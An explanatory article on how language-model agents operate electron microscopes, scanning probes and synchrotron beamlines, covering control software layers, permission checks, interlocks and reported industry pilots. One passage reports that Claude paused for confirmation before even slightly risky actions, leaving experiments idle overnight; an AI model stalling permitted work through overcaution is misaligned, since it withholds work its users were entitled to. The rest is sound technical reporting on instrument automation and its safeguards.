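# LLM agents that control electron microscopes, scanning probes and synchrotron beamlines

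## What does it mean for an AI agent to control a scientific instrument?

An AI agent controls a scientific instrument when a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the instrument's next action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Since 2024, laboratories have connected such agents to electron microscopes, scanning probe microscopes and synchrotron X-ray beamlines, which measure matter down to the scale of molecules and atoms. The model only produces text, which several layers of software, most of them older than the model, turn into movement.

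### From a sentence to a motor

Tilting a sample in an electron microscope takes one short command, which passes through all of these layers. In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to TEAM 0.5, a microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They asked it in ordinary words for a tilt series, a set of images at successive angles from which software can reconstruct a three-dimensional shape. The series ran from 0° to 20° in 5° steps, with refocusing after each step.

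The model runs in the cloud. Along with the request, it receives a list of tools, named operations and the parameters each one accepts. To tilt the sample, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run one of those operations, in this case a stage movement with the angle as a parameter. The call goes to the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, checks its calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness more narrowly, as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. At Berkeley, the harness was Claude Code, running on a user's laptop.

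Claude Code sends the call to a server on a support computer using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools and data to language models. The computers that run the microscope have no internet connection, so the support computer relays the call over a local network to a second small server on the control computer. That server calls the manufacturer's scripting interface, and the manufacturer's software moves the stage. The reply returns as text along the same path.

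In this experiment, Claude called tools that ran fixed routines and wrote no code itself. The tool for taking an image ran about 35 lines of code that checked the settings, linked the detector and saved the data. It returned the file name and a few statistics, chiefly the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the image's brightness, so Claude worked through the tilt series without seeing any of the images. Wall and colleagues had tried returning whole images, but got mixed results at a higher cost.

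The lowest layers are easier to see at a beamline, because its staff assemble them from separate parts. The software that reads and sets an instrument's devices is called a *control system*, and many synchrotrons use an open-source one called EPICS. *High-resolution soft-X-ray beamline ADRESS at Swiss Light Source* (2009) describes a design in which EPICS carries a request over the network to an input-output controller, a program on a dedicated real-time computer. A motor controller then drives a stepping motor, and an encoder measures the resulting position. Because the real-time computer handles the motion, network delays do not disturb it. Input-output controllers also translate each device's own protocol into the common EPICS one, which takes up most of the effort in EPICS-based beamline control, according to *Better automation of beamline control at HEPS* (2022).

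That division of labour suits language models, which are slow compared with a motor. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) judged that the models of that year were not yet suited to real-time control or to decisions in under a second.

Many beamlines run whole experiments through Bluesky, open-source Python software that sits above the control system. A client submits a *plan*, a defined sequence of moves and measurements, as a single unit. *Message Protocol*, part of the documentation from NSLS-II, the synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory, specifies that a plan's code must not communicate with hardware. A separate program, the RunEngine, interprets the plan and communicates with the hardware. It also watches for interruptions and, according to NSLS-II, leaves the hardware in a safe state at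 the end. An agent gets these protections if it submits a plan, but not if it sends individual motor commands.

### What comes back

A stage commanded to move to 5° may not reach it. The value that the instrument reports afterwards is the *readback*, which control software stores separately from the commanded value. The EPICS motor software hosted by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland can take its readback from the motor controller or from an encoder. When a motor hits a limit switch, the software overwrites the commanded value with the readback so that the two agree. *The RunEngine*, a BCDA-APS guide for beamline users at Argonne National Laboratory, lists the latest setpoint (the commanded value) and the current position under different names, each fetched by its own line of code. An agent that reads the setpoint instead of the position will report success even if the motor did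 not reach its target.

A *state-changing call* alters the instrument or the sample, while other tool calls only read. Some MCP servers show this difference in their tool names. For example, a small electron microscopy server on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers both `get_stage_position` and `set_stage_position`. MCP itself has a separate category for read-only data. Pycroscopy's *mcp server*, documentation for a microscope-control package, calls this category resources and distinguishes it from tools, which execute something.

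Reading data from an instrument can also change the sample. An electron beam can damage the specimen, and an X-ray measurement can permanently alter a sample. For fragile samples, data acquisition should therefore be classed as a state-changing call.

### The three instruments

An electron microscope forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light. In the transmission type, the beam passes through a very thin specimen. The scanning variant moves a focused probe across the specimen point by point. The instrument can also record diffraction patterns and chemical information. The operator sets the accelerating voltage, focus, beam tilt and stage position, corrects lens distortions and chooses detectors, often through separate programs spread over several monitors. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A New Age of Electron Microscopy*, the instrument is limited because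 it needs a skilled operator and can focus on only a very small area at a time. Many of the best microscopes belong to shared facilities such as Berkeley's Molecular Foundry, where researchers of varying experience come for short projects and have little time to learn one machine's peculiarities.

A scanning probe microscope builds an image line by line, without a lens, by moving a very sharp tip over a surface and recording a force, an electric current or another local response at each point. The operator positions the tip, sets the size and path of the scan, takes spectra at chosen points and sometimes applies voltage pulses to change the material. Scanning is slow and can wear both the tip and the sample. *Synergizing Human Expertise and AI Efficiency with Language Model for Microscopy Operation* (Liu, Checa and Vasudevan, 2024) states that mastering microscopy for scientific discovery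 often takes years of training, so skilled operators, like instrument time, are scarce.

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces extremely intense X-rays, and a beamline is one of the experimental stations that use them. In an X-ray scattering experiment, the beam passes through a material and a detector behind it records a pattern of peaks and rings that encodes the material's molecular and nanoscale structure. The operator moves the sample, opens and closes the shutter, triggers the detector and often controls the temperature. Research teams receive a limited number of hours, called *beamtime*, and may wait months for more. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, report that setting up a basic self-steering experiment at their Brookhaven beamline used to take roughly six hours and usually required three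 experts, in acquisition, analysis and optimisation, whose schedules had to align. Complex changes could be delayed until the next beamtime cycle.

### Scripts, optimisers and agents

Electron microscopes, scanning probes and synchrotron beamlines ran without people at the controls long before language models could operate them. The simplest way to do this is fixed automation, in which someone writes down the steps and the machine repeats them. *Automated end-station at the soft X-ray beamline featuring robotic air-to-ultrahigh-vacuum sample transfer* (2026) describes a station that runs unstaffed. A robot carries samples into the vacuum chamber and the system collects the data, while researchers set the objectives and interpret the results. A script can contain loops and conditions, but its author has to foresee the situations they handle.

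Numerical optimisers go further and choose the next measurement from the data so far. Noack, Yager and colleagues (2019), in *A Kriging-Based Approach to Autonomous Experimentation with Applications to X-Ray Scattering*, ran such experiments at Brookhaven's beamline 11-BM. Their method is a form of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical technique that estimates both a quantity and the uncertainty of the estimate. Write *p* for a setting of the experiment, such as a position on the sample or an annealing temperature, and ρ(*p*) for the measured result. The program predicts the result at an untried setting as a weighted sum of the results in hand:

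ρₛ(*p*) = Σ *wᵢ*(*p*) ρ(*pᵢ*)

The weights depend on how strongly results at different settings are correlated. Noack and colleagues modelled this correlation as falling with the distance *h* between settings as e^(−*ah*), and the program refitted *a* after every measurement. The same calculation gives an expected error σ²(*p*), which is zero at settings already measured (ignoring measurement noise) and grows in the gaps between them. The program then searched for the setting with the largest expected error and measured there, repeating until the error fell below a threshold the user had set. Bluesky moved the hardware, a second program analysed each scattering pattern, and nobody intervened during the run.

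The goal can be something other than a complete map. In the January 2023 X-ray study *Autonomous discovery of emergent morphologies in directed self-assembly of block copolymer blends*, the researchers switched among three objectives during one experiment. The first was solely to reduce uncertainty. Gaussian-process steering is still in use. In *Toward Unified Autonomous Scattering Experiments*, Koepp, Sochor and colleagues (2026) applied it at synchrotrons in Berkeley and Hamburg.

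An LLM *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. The agent that Xie and colleagues built with GPT-4.1 is a minimal example. It prompted the model for Python code, ran the code on a bench instrument that measures current and voltage, and returned the output or error message to the model, repeating this until the measurement worked. The beamline literature uses the word "agent" more loosely. The agents in *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) are Bayesian optimisers, similar to Noack's program, and contain no language model.

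An optimiser's next step can only be another point in a space that a person has defined, scored by a number that a person has chosen, whereas an agent can call any tool on its list, in any order, with any parameters the tool accepts. This freedom let Claude do a task that no single tool performed. When Wall and colleagues asked it to keep focusing until the image's standard deviation peaked, it changed the focus and took images until the figure dropped, then went back one step. But the same request produced different sequences of actions on repeated attempts. The researchers expected dedicated software to outperform an agent on any single well-defined task in the near term.

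The 2026 Brookhaven work combines these methods. A language model interprets the scientist's aims and coordinates the programs, a Gaussian process picks the measurement points, and Bluesky moves the sample.

### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean that an agent is able to send commands, that it is allowed to send them, or that nobody else may send them at the same time. Any one of these can be true without the others.

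An agent can operate only the parts of an instrument that engineers have connected to it. The Berkeley agent could not operate a part of the microscope unless someone had written a tool for it, even if a user asked it to.

An agent may be able to take an action without being permitted to. The microscope server on PyPI has a tool that moves the stage and a setting, `allow_stage_motion`, that governs its use. The MCP specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different authorisation, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but someone still has to write the rules. EAA's *Creating Async-Safe MCP Servers*, documentation for a package that orchestrates agents, leaves the safety policy to each facility and asks facilities to keep their instrument tools in separate software.

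Exclusive control matters because an instrument has one stage and usually one sample. Two clients authorised to move the stage can spoil each other's measurements even if neither makes an error. Luthra and colleagues let their agents analyse data and write reports in parallel, but instrument commands ran largely one at a time. Bluesky's Queue Server enforces this order in software by accepting plans from several clients and running them one at a time. Wall and colleagues used a simpler arrangement in which a person set the stage height by hand, and then only the language model made changes to the microscope during the experiments.

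A *control grant* gives one client exclusive permission to issue state-changing calls within a stated scope and until a stated end. *Interlocks* operate independently of control grants and block dangerous states regardless of who gave the command. At the ADRESS beamline, for example, a separate equipment protection system links temperature and pressure readings to the shutter and valves.

### From written code to sustained experiments

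The language models in the first experiments were not agents, because people supplied the feedback throughout. In January 2024 Liu and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave GPT-4 the manual for their in-house microscope software and asked it for scripts. It handled single commands well, such as setting a drive frequency of 380 kHz, and could string several measurements together. It failed where the manual had little detail about the hardware. Asked for a spiral scan with 5 volts on the tip, it put the voltage into the scanning function, which did not work that way. Asked to pulse the sample at chosen spots, it wrote a single step, but the software needed separate steps to move the tip and apply the pulse. It produced a correct script after the researchers pointed it to the right functions.

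Later that year, *VISION* (Mathur, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reported the first voice-controlled beamtime, at 11-BM, the same beamline where Noack's optimiser had run. One model transcribed the scientist's speech, another sorted the request and a third wrote the Bluesky code, which the scientist could edit and had to confirm before it ran. The team used this system to move a polymer film, heat it, trigger the detector and note a phase transition at around 255°C. On 120 short test commands, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote correct code 83% of the time, which explains the confirmation step. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

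Mathur and colleagues called VISION an assistant because its models ran in a fixed order. They reserved "agent" for systems whose parts interact repeatedly and adapt. VISION also did not have exclusive control of the beamline, since it imitated keystrokes in the same terminal where the scientist typed. Its developers considered this method fragile and hoped to replace it, possibly with the Queue Server.

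By November 2026, members of the same Brookhaven group had built a successor, VISION-CC, on Claude Code. Luthra and colleagues describe three sessions at 11-BM, totaling more than 50 active hours, in which one scientist directed a team of agents that mapped films of tiny crystals. Preparing the agent team took 52 minutes in the first session and 16 in the third. When the scientist asked for a change to the steering, such as a new objective or search region, the first measurement with that change came a median of 22 minutes later. These times come from one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, so they may not transfer to other laboratories. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text that passed between people and agents but made about a third of the decisions on the ideas that came up.

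## Which instruments can software already operate?

Agents could control beamline 11-BM because ordinary programs were already moving its motors and reading its detector in 2019, when Noack's optimiser ran there. The three kinds of instrument differ widely in how open they are to software. Programs can reach most beamline devices through open systems. Electron microscopes use proprietary programs from several companies, each controlling different functions, and almost every maker of scanning probe microscopes has its own scripting method.

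### Beamlines

A beamline's devices come from many companies, so synchrotron staff needed a common way to address them long before language models existed. One such system, EPICS, gives each value a name on the facility's network. A program that knows the name can read the value and, where the facility allows, write a new one. Tango, an open-source control system that began at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, gives each device attributes, such as a motor's position, and commands, such as stop.

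At this level, a program can move a motor to position 5 but has no information about whether the motor carries the sample or a mirror. The next layer up adds that information. Ophyd, the hardware library that accompanies Bluesky, groups control-system values into Python objects, so a detector with dozens of EPICS values becomes one object that a plan can trigger and read. BLISS does a similar job at the ESRF, where scientists use it to run scans from a Python command line. All four systems are open source and work over a network, so an agent does not have to run on the beamline's own computers.

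People still mount the samples at stations without a robot, and they adjust whatever nobody has fitted with a motor.

### Electron microscopes

A scanning transmission electron microscope often combines hardware from several companies, each with its own software. Pratiush, Houston and colleagues describe one at the University of Tennessee in *stemOrchestrator*. Thermo Fisher's AutoScript controls imaging, X-ray spectra and diffraction. Gatan's DigitalMicrograph controls the spectrometer that measures how much energy the electrons lose in the sample. CEOS's software controls the corrector for lens distortions. The team's open-source package provides a single Python interface to all three. They call incompatible programming interfaces a significant obstacle to automation and report that people still operate these microscopes mainly by hand.

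Pratiush and colleagues tested the package on gold nanoparticles embedded in titanium dioxide. The program took an image, outlined more than 100 particles with an image-recognition model called Segment Anything, and measured each particle in three ways. For 100 particles, the energy-loss spectra took about 3 minutes, the X-ray spectra 7 and the diffraction patterns 10. The researchers compare this with 10 to 12 hours for conventional energy-loss work on the same number of particles, but the conventional method collects far more data because it records a spectrum at every pixel of an image. At the shortest exposure setting, 20 milliseconds per particle, 100 energy-loss exposures take 2 seconds, so most of the 3 minutes presumably went on positioning, communication and saving data.

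The sample can also drift between the image and the measurement. The package compares a new image with a reference, calculates the shift, and moves the beam or the stage to compensate. In one demonstration, the researchers deliberately displaced the stage, measured a horizontal shift of 37.14 pixels, and found no remaining shift after the correction. This function matters more for agents than for scripts, because the sample keeps drifting while a language model generates its next step.

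Pratiush and colleagues used a language model only to interpret images. The model compared the crystal orientation in a new image with one from the literature and decided whether to tilt the stage. They did not use it to run whole experiments, which they left for future work.

Software can also control microscopes from other makers. JEOL has a Python library, PyJEM, for controlling the lenses, deflectors, stage and detectors of its instruments. SerialEM, a free program from the University of Colorado, automates tilt series and long imaging sessions on microscopes from several manufacturers, and users can extend it with scripts. A person still loads the specimen on most transmission microscopes.

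### Scanning probe microscopes

In *afspm*, Sullivan, Valdés and colleagues (2026) compared the scripting interfaces of 11 makers of scanning probe controllers and found no programming language that all of them support. Some controllers run scripts inside the manufacturer's own program, which uses JavaScript at Park Systems and IGOR at Asylum Research. Others come with a library for a particular language, such as Nanosurf's for Python, or accept messages from a separate program written in any language. The researchers took this information from datasheets and marketing documents and warn that it may contain errors.

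The open-source framework afspm accepts one set of generic commands and translates them for each scanning probe microscope's controller. A script can start and stop a scan, set its area and resolution, position the probe, take a spectrum at one point, and adjust the feedback that keeps the tip at the right height. It can also read back these settings and the microscope's current state. Monitoring programs can take over temporarily to fix a problem. Users can add commands, but the basic set is designed for use after a person has chosen the operating mode and the type of spectroscopy.

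Sullivan and colleagues built translators for four controllers, including SPECS's Nanonis, which accepts commands as network messages. They tested the Nanonis translator on the manufacturer's simulator, which has the same interface as the real controller. The test confirmed that commands arrive and replies return, but it involved no tip or surface. A Scienta Omicron microscope failed two of the tests because its version of the control software had no command to stop a scan or a spectrum, so an agent could start a scan through the interface but only a person could stop it.

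afspm reads images from files saved on disk, because only some controllers give access to live data. An agent would therefore usually receive an image after the scan had finished, too late to stop it if the first few lines went wrong.

The researchers also used afspm to run an Asylum atomic force microscope for about 16 hours, with no language model involved. The program imaged the same area of a test sample repeatedly and corrected for thermal drift. Before the run, the researchers used an automatic routine to tune the cantilever that carries the tip, and they set the height feedback by hand. They checked that the program followed the drift but did not measure how precise the correction was.

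AEcroscoPy, another package for scanning probes, already includes a language-model agent. In *About LLM and Agentic AI in AEcroscoPy*, Liu (2026) reports that users can move the tip, scan and apply voltage pulses by describing what they want. Liu's example is a request for a 5-micrometre scan, a −5-volt pulse at the centre and an image of the result. GPT-4 had failed at a similar request in January 2024. Liu gives no success rate for the newer agent.

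The afspm and stemOrchestrator developers both suggest connecting their software to Bluesky, which would let one plan coordinate a microscope with other instruments. Sullivan and colleagues point out that even with Bluesky, commands must still be translated for each probe controller.

The table compares the main interfaces. The entries for AutoScript, DigitalMicrograph and Nanonis cover only what the projects above used, and the manufacturers may offer more.

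| Interface | Open or proprietary | Software can read | Software can set | Remote access | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPICS and Tango | Open | Positions, sensor readings, device states | Motor targets, shutters, detector settings | Facility network | Mounting samples where there is no robot; parts without motors |
| Bluesky with Ophyd; BLISS | Open | Scan data and device values | Whole scans as well as single devices | Through the control system | As above |
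| Thermo Fisher AutoScript | Proprietary | Images, X-ray spectra, diffraction patterns | Beam, stage, detectors | Yes; linked to a supercomputer at Tennessee | Loading the specimen, on most microscopes |
| Gatan DigitalMicrograph | Proprietary | Energy-loss spectra | Spectrum acquisition | Through a server program | As above |
| JEOL PyJEM | Manufacturer's library | Lens, stage and detector values; images | Lenses, deflectors, stage, detectors | Local network | As above |
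| SerialEM | Free | Images, stage and lens values | Stage, focus, beam position, image series | External Python scripts | As above |
| Nanonis | Proprietary | Scan settings, probe position, feedback settings | The same | Network messages | Operating mode, type of spectroscopy |
| afspm | Open | As Nanonis, plus saved scans and spectra | As Nanonis | Can run across several computers | As Nanonis; initial tuning |

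### The Model Hardware Standard

Each of these interfaces needs its own connection to an agent. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common specification for connecting agents to physical devices. It grew out of a collaboration with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus. Any language model can use it, and it covers laboratory and factory equipment, including microscopes, robotic arms and liquid dispensers.

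MHS is built around a standard driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver offers the same two basic kinds of command, *read* (for example, to get a temperature) and *write* (to set one). These correspond roughly to reading and state-changing calls, and the same caveat about fragile samples applies.

An agent cannot learn from the commands alone how heavy a robot arm is or how far it can safely swing. That information is often in a paper manual or the operator's memory. With MHS, the user either writes this information into the driver as *tags* in ordinary language or answers questions from an agent that writes the tags. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent new to the device starts from this file.

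The agent can then operate the device through MCP, from the command line, or by writing code. Code suits jobs that are long or too fast for a language model to handle step by step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could predict the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command, with no further reasoning by the model.

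*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a common driver cannot work out accurate limits for itself or guarantee that the tags are complete. If a user enters a stage limit that is 2 millimetres too generous, the driver will enforce the wrong limit. The paper recommends additions such as units and calibration data, a dry-run mode, and an emergency stop that works without the model.

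MBF Bioscience is building an MHS driver for ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes. MBF says an agent will be able to set the scan area, timing and channels, receive images as the microscope records them, and monitor the instrument's state. According to the company, the driver checks the whole configuration before it allows a recording to start, and only a few settings can change during a run. An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware instead of waiting behind other commands. When MBF published this description, it was still testing the driver and had not released it to customers.

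### What the pilots achieved

The most detailed results come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from atoms controlled by lasers. Feedback circuits hold each laser at the exact frequency it needs, a state called a *lock*. After a large disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency that looks like a successful lock. To recover, an operator must sweep a coarse control far enough to free the laser, catch the right frequency on the way back, and check it against an independent wavelength reference. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that this takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes.

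QuEra gave this problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of hardware. Through MHS, Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the result and revised the method, often overnight. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an IT company's account of the pilots, four instances of Claude shared the work. One proposed a change, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script and a fourth read the log. The finished program first reads the instruments to identify the kind of disturbance, then adjusts only the relevant controls.

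In the final test, the program restored the correct lock in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. It took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra traced the five failures to one condition of the test rig, and the program correctly reported each of them. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time.

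Claude wrote the program but took no part in those 700 recoveries. The program ran as ordinary code that engineers could inspect. The 99.3% therefore measures the performance of software that an agent developed through experiments on hardware, and is only weak evidence of how reliably an agent would control a laser from moment to moment.

QuEra's earlier, hand-written program succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. QuEra reports that the program required two to three weeks of work by a team of specialists, while Digital Trends and noze report months. The blog elmerdata.ai, in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, traces the longer figure to Anthropic's announcement. Because these accounts differ, the saving in labour is less certain than the recovery rate.

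Claude stayed in control for a second task, tuning the 12 linked settings of the feedback circuit, and cut the remaining frequency noise by a factor of five. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour. After the tuning, it stayed locked for about 19 hours unattended. QuEra then compared the result with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that Claude had not been able to optimise against. The two were indistinguishable across most of the frequency range, but the manual tuning had left a resonance near 220 kHz that Claude's settings suppressed about a thousandfold.

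According to noze, Claude also showed two weaknesses in the pilot. It could not diagnose hardware faults, and it stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

The drug company Genentech ran into the first weakness in a different form when it used MHS to automate a standard test for protein concentration, in which a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader work in sequence. Protein solutions foam easily, and the bubbles interfere with the sensors that detect liquid. Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs and retried in the same well with different settings. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this produced more foam. The researchers had to explain that the cause was physical. According to noze,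 Claude then moved to a clean well and mixed less, and did so for the rest of the run. Retrying makes sense for many software errors, but each attempt on a physical sample can make the next one harder.

At Carnegie Mellon University, the team first tested whether the system would refuse to start under unsafe conditions. They created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved, according to noze, which describes this as the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the pilots. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only six known faults in one laboratory.

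An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then measured how a response changed with the concentration of a dye. The highest concentrations saturated the reading and the curve fitted poorly, so the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre and reran the experiment without human intervention. The team had designed the workflow to allow this, but elmerdata.ai notes that the published account does not describe how they set limits on the agent, such as how many plates it could use.

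In the pilot closest to the instruments in the previous section, Arco Bast at Janelia used MHS to steer a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and capture side views. Another Janelia microscope had needed seven programs from different vendors, which had to be started in a fixed order. MHS replaced the connections between them with a single record of the instrument's state that any program could read. According to noze, adding a camera then took minutes instead of days. The driver also limits laser power, so an agent cannot accidentally bleach the sample.

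Some work in these pilots remained manual, even where the summaries suggest otherwise. Anthropic describes an agent at the University of Washington that monitors a DNA-copying reaction and halts it at the right moment. In elmerdata.ai's more detailed account, the agent asks the researcher whether to stop and then carries out the decision. At the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube and the system arranged for a centrifuge to remove them, but a person had to be messaged on Slack to carry the samples there and back.

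Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic and its partners, who chose which projects to present. The results show that agents can operate a wide range of equipment through one kind of driver, but they do not include a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Older laboratory standards

Laboratories had common device interfaces before MHS. SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory instruments, dates from 2018. Each device publishes a description of its functions in a fixed format, and other programs on the network can find the device and call those functions. SiLA 2 software is available in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. OPC UA, a standard from industrial automation, gained an extension called LADS for laboratory devices in January 2024. LADS describes an instrument's functional units, programs and operating states, and can include information such as calibration status.

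Both standards are designed for conventional client programs, whose possible steps are written in advance. *LAP* (2026) argues that this makes SiLA 2 a poor fit for agents. SiLA 2's descriptions are fixed when the developer designs the interface, and they have no standard place for each function's physical safety limits or hazards. SiLA 2 also doesn't help a model work out whether an instrument, in its current state, can do what a scientist has asked for in natural language. The paper finds LADS similarly limited because it relies on templates and cannot compose new procedures during a run.

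*LAP* proposes a competing protocol, so stressing these gaps helps its case. In its design, each instrument has a card that lists its physical limits, the hazard class of each function, its calibration and the uncertainty of its results. The card also has tags that link functions to the purposes a scientist might name.

MHS addresses part of the same problem, since its reference file is written for a language model and includes the limits. But SiLA 2 and OPC UA have public specifications and software that laboratories can install today. When noze looked on 29 August, Anthropic had not published the text of MHS, a licence or a test suite for driver compliance. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview. elmerdata.ai found no evidence that MHS performs better than the existing standards, and none of the pilots ran the same task through MHS and an existing standard.

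### Instruments without a programming interface

MHS does not yet support devices that lack a programming interface, and many laboratories own at least one such device. The plate reader at Carnegie Mellon could only be operated through its on-screen program, so the team wrote a driver that controlled the program's graphical interface.

Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*, used the same idea to control a whole microscope at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. It is a Kerr microscope, an optical instrument that uses polarised light to make magnetic patterns visible, but the method could work for any instrument with an on-screen control program. The team studied skyrmions, tiny stable whirls of magnetisation that may be useful for storing data.

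AgentKerr records the mouse movements and keystrokes as a researcher demonstrates each operation once. When the agent later requests the same operation with a different value, AgentKerr edits the recording and replays it. It then uses text recognition and image analysis to check on the screen that the operation worked. This check confirms only what the control program displays, which may be a measured value or just the commanded one.

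The agent cannot send mouse clicks directly. Its requests, and any code it writes, first pass through a fixed policy that limits values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths, so the limits hold even if the model makes a mistake. Instruments with a programming interface can also connect behind this layer.

A separate neural network, trained on Kerr images, finds the skyrmions and measures their position, size and shape at about 30 frames per second. The agent works mainly from these measurements, because language models still sometimes misread such images. Leutner and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the run they describe most fully, the agent had to turn a striped magnetic pattern into round skyrmions without being given a procedure. It chose the length of each magnetic pulse after measuring the effect of the previous one. At the seventh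 step a pulse destroyed the skyrmions, and the agent created them again and continued.

The researchers present this run as representative but give no success rate across runs and no error rate for the replayed input. A software update that moves a button, or an unexpected dialog box, could make a recording useless. VISION's developers at Brookhaven had the same concern about imitating keystrokes. The Mainz team plans to replace the recordings with a direct programming interface.

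## How does a request in plain words become a physical action?

Most beamlines already have the programming interface that the Mainz team still wants, but their staff must decide how much of it a language model may use. The Advanced Light Source (ALS), the synchrotron at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has two systems that differ on this point, although both run on the agent software Osprey. At beamline 5.3.1, the model chooses from a list of ready-made operations, while in the control room of the storage ring, which supplies all the beamlines, the model writes its own Python code.

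### A manganese scan at beamline 5.3.1

Beamline 5.3.1 provides X-rays of 2.45 to 12 kiloelectronvolts (keV). One of its measurements is X-ray absorption near-edge spectroscopy (XANES). An element absorbs X-rays much more strongly once their energy is high enough to knock out one of its inner electrons. This energy is called the absorption edge, and the spectrum near it reveals the element's chemical state. To record that spectrum, the beamline steps the X-ray energy across the edge and reads a detector at each step.

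*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes a user requesting a manganese scan at 25 keV, which is the wrong energy. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the request and a list of operations, which the developers call *capabilities*. Each capability has a description for the model, which includes its parameters and their permitted ranges, and separate code that carries it out on this beamline. The capability `scan`, for example, takes a detector, a motor, a start, an end and a number of steps. Other capabilities only look up information or analyse data.

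The manganese request needs two of them. The first, `xray_absorption_edges`, looks up the edge in a reference database, because the developers did not want the agent to rely on the model's memory for physical constants. The manganese edge is at about 6,539 electronvolts (eV), roughly a quarter of the requested energy. The agent identifies the mismatch and proposes a corrected scan instead of running the original.

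The second capability is `scan`. In the team's experiment, the user asked for 61 points spanning 30 eV on either side of each edge. For manganese, the scan runs from 6,509 to 6,569 eV in steps of 1 eV.

The proposed plan appears in Finch, the beamline's graphical interface, where the user can approve, change or reject it. The paper describes this approval as required in one place and optional in another, so it is probably a setting. Osprey, which has no direct connection to EPICS, then sends the plan to the Bluesky Queue Server. The Queue Server checks the plan, and Bluesky's RunEngine works through the energies one by one. At each energy, the hardware library Ophyd sends a new setting to EPICS, which drives the motors of the monochromator, the device that selects a single X-ray energy. The detector then takes a reading. The language model has no part in these steps. The user watches the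 spectrum build up in Finch and can pause or stop the scan.

The beamline cannot go above 12 keV, so its control software should reject a scan at 25 keV anyway. The database matters more for errors within the beamline's range. If the user asked for manganese but gave the energy of the cobalt edge, the motor limits would not block the scan, and the spectrum would contain no manganese edge.

The experiment covered manganese, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc, and all five edges appeared at the expected energies. For comparison, an experienced user prepared the same job with Bluesky commands. Looking up the edges, choosing the settings and writing the plans took about 4 minutes by hand and about 1 minute with the agent. The scans took equally long because both methods ran equivalent plans. The comparison involved only one user, so the usual saving could be larger or smaller. The developers also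 wanted to help new and infrequent users, who might save more time, but the comparison did not include any.

The agent had more to decide in a second experiment, in which the X-ray beam skimmed a polymer film on silicon at a fraction of a degree. It planned an automatic alignment and then a scan of the angle from 0.25° to 0.55° in 31 points. It suggested 0.37° as the initial angle, but the images had the best signal-to-noise ratio at about 0.45°, which the scan also covered.

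Since each capability's description is separate from its code, the same request can in principle work at beamlines with different hardware. The team tested this in simulation with a request to study structures 250 to 500 ångströms in size. In X-ray scattering, a size *d* corresponds to a momentum transfer *q* = 2π/*d*, here about 0.013 to 0.025 per ångström. On a simulated beamline with adjustable settings, the agent chose an energy of 6 keV and a detector distance of 1.5 metres. On another, fixed at 10 keV and 3 metres, it found that the existing settings would work. When the user requested a scan across the copper edge on the fixed-energy beamline, the agent reported that this was impossible.

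### What the Queue Server checks

The Queue Server runs its own checks on every plan, whether a person or an agent submits it. Bluesky's *Validation of Queue Items* lists them. The plan and its devices must be on the list permitted for the user's group, the parameters must fit the plan, and numbers must fall within any range the facility has specified. The server checks a plan when it arrives and again just before it runs, in case the permissions have changed. If one plan in a batch fails a check, the server rejects the whole batch. A plan that passes can still fail when it runs, and the checks cannot establish whether the measurement makes sense for the sample.

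Besides ready-made operations, the Queue Server accepts uploaded Python scripts that can define new plans or modify existing devices, according to Bluesky's *Introduction*. An agent with access to all of the server's functions could therefore write its own operations. The agent at beamline 5.3.1 has a fixed menu because its developers gave it no other capabilities.

The server can also finish its queue after the program that submitted the plans has crashed. This protects an overnight experiment from a failure of the agent, but closing the agent does not stop the motors. To stop them, someone has to stop both the queue and the running plan.

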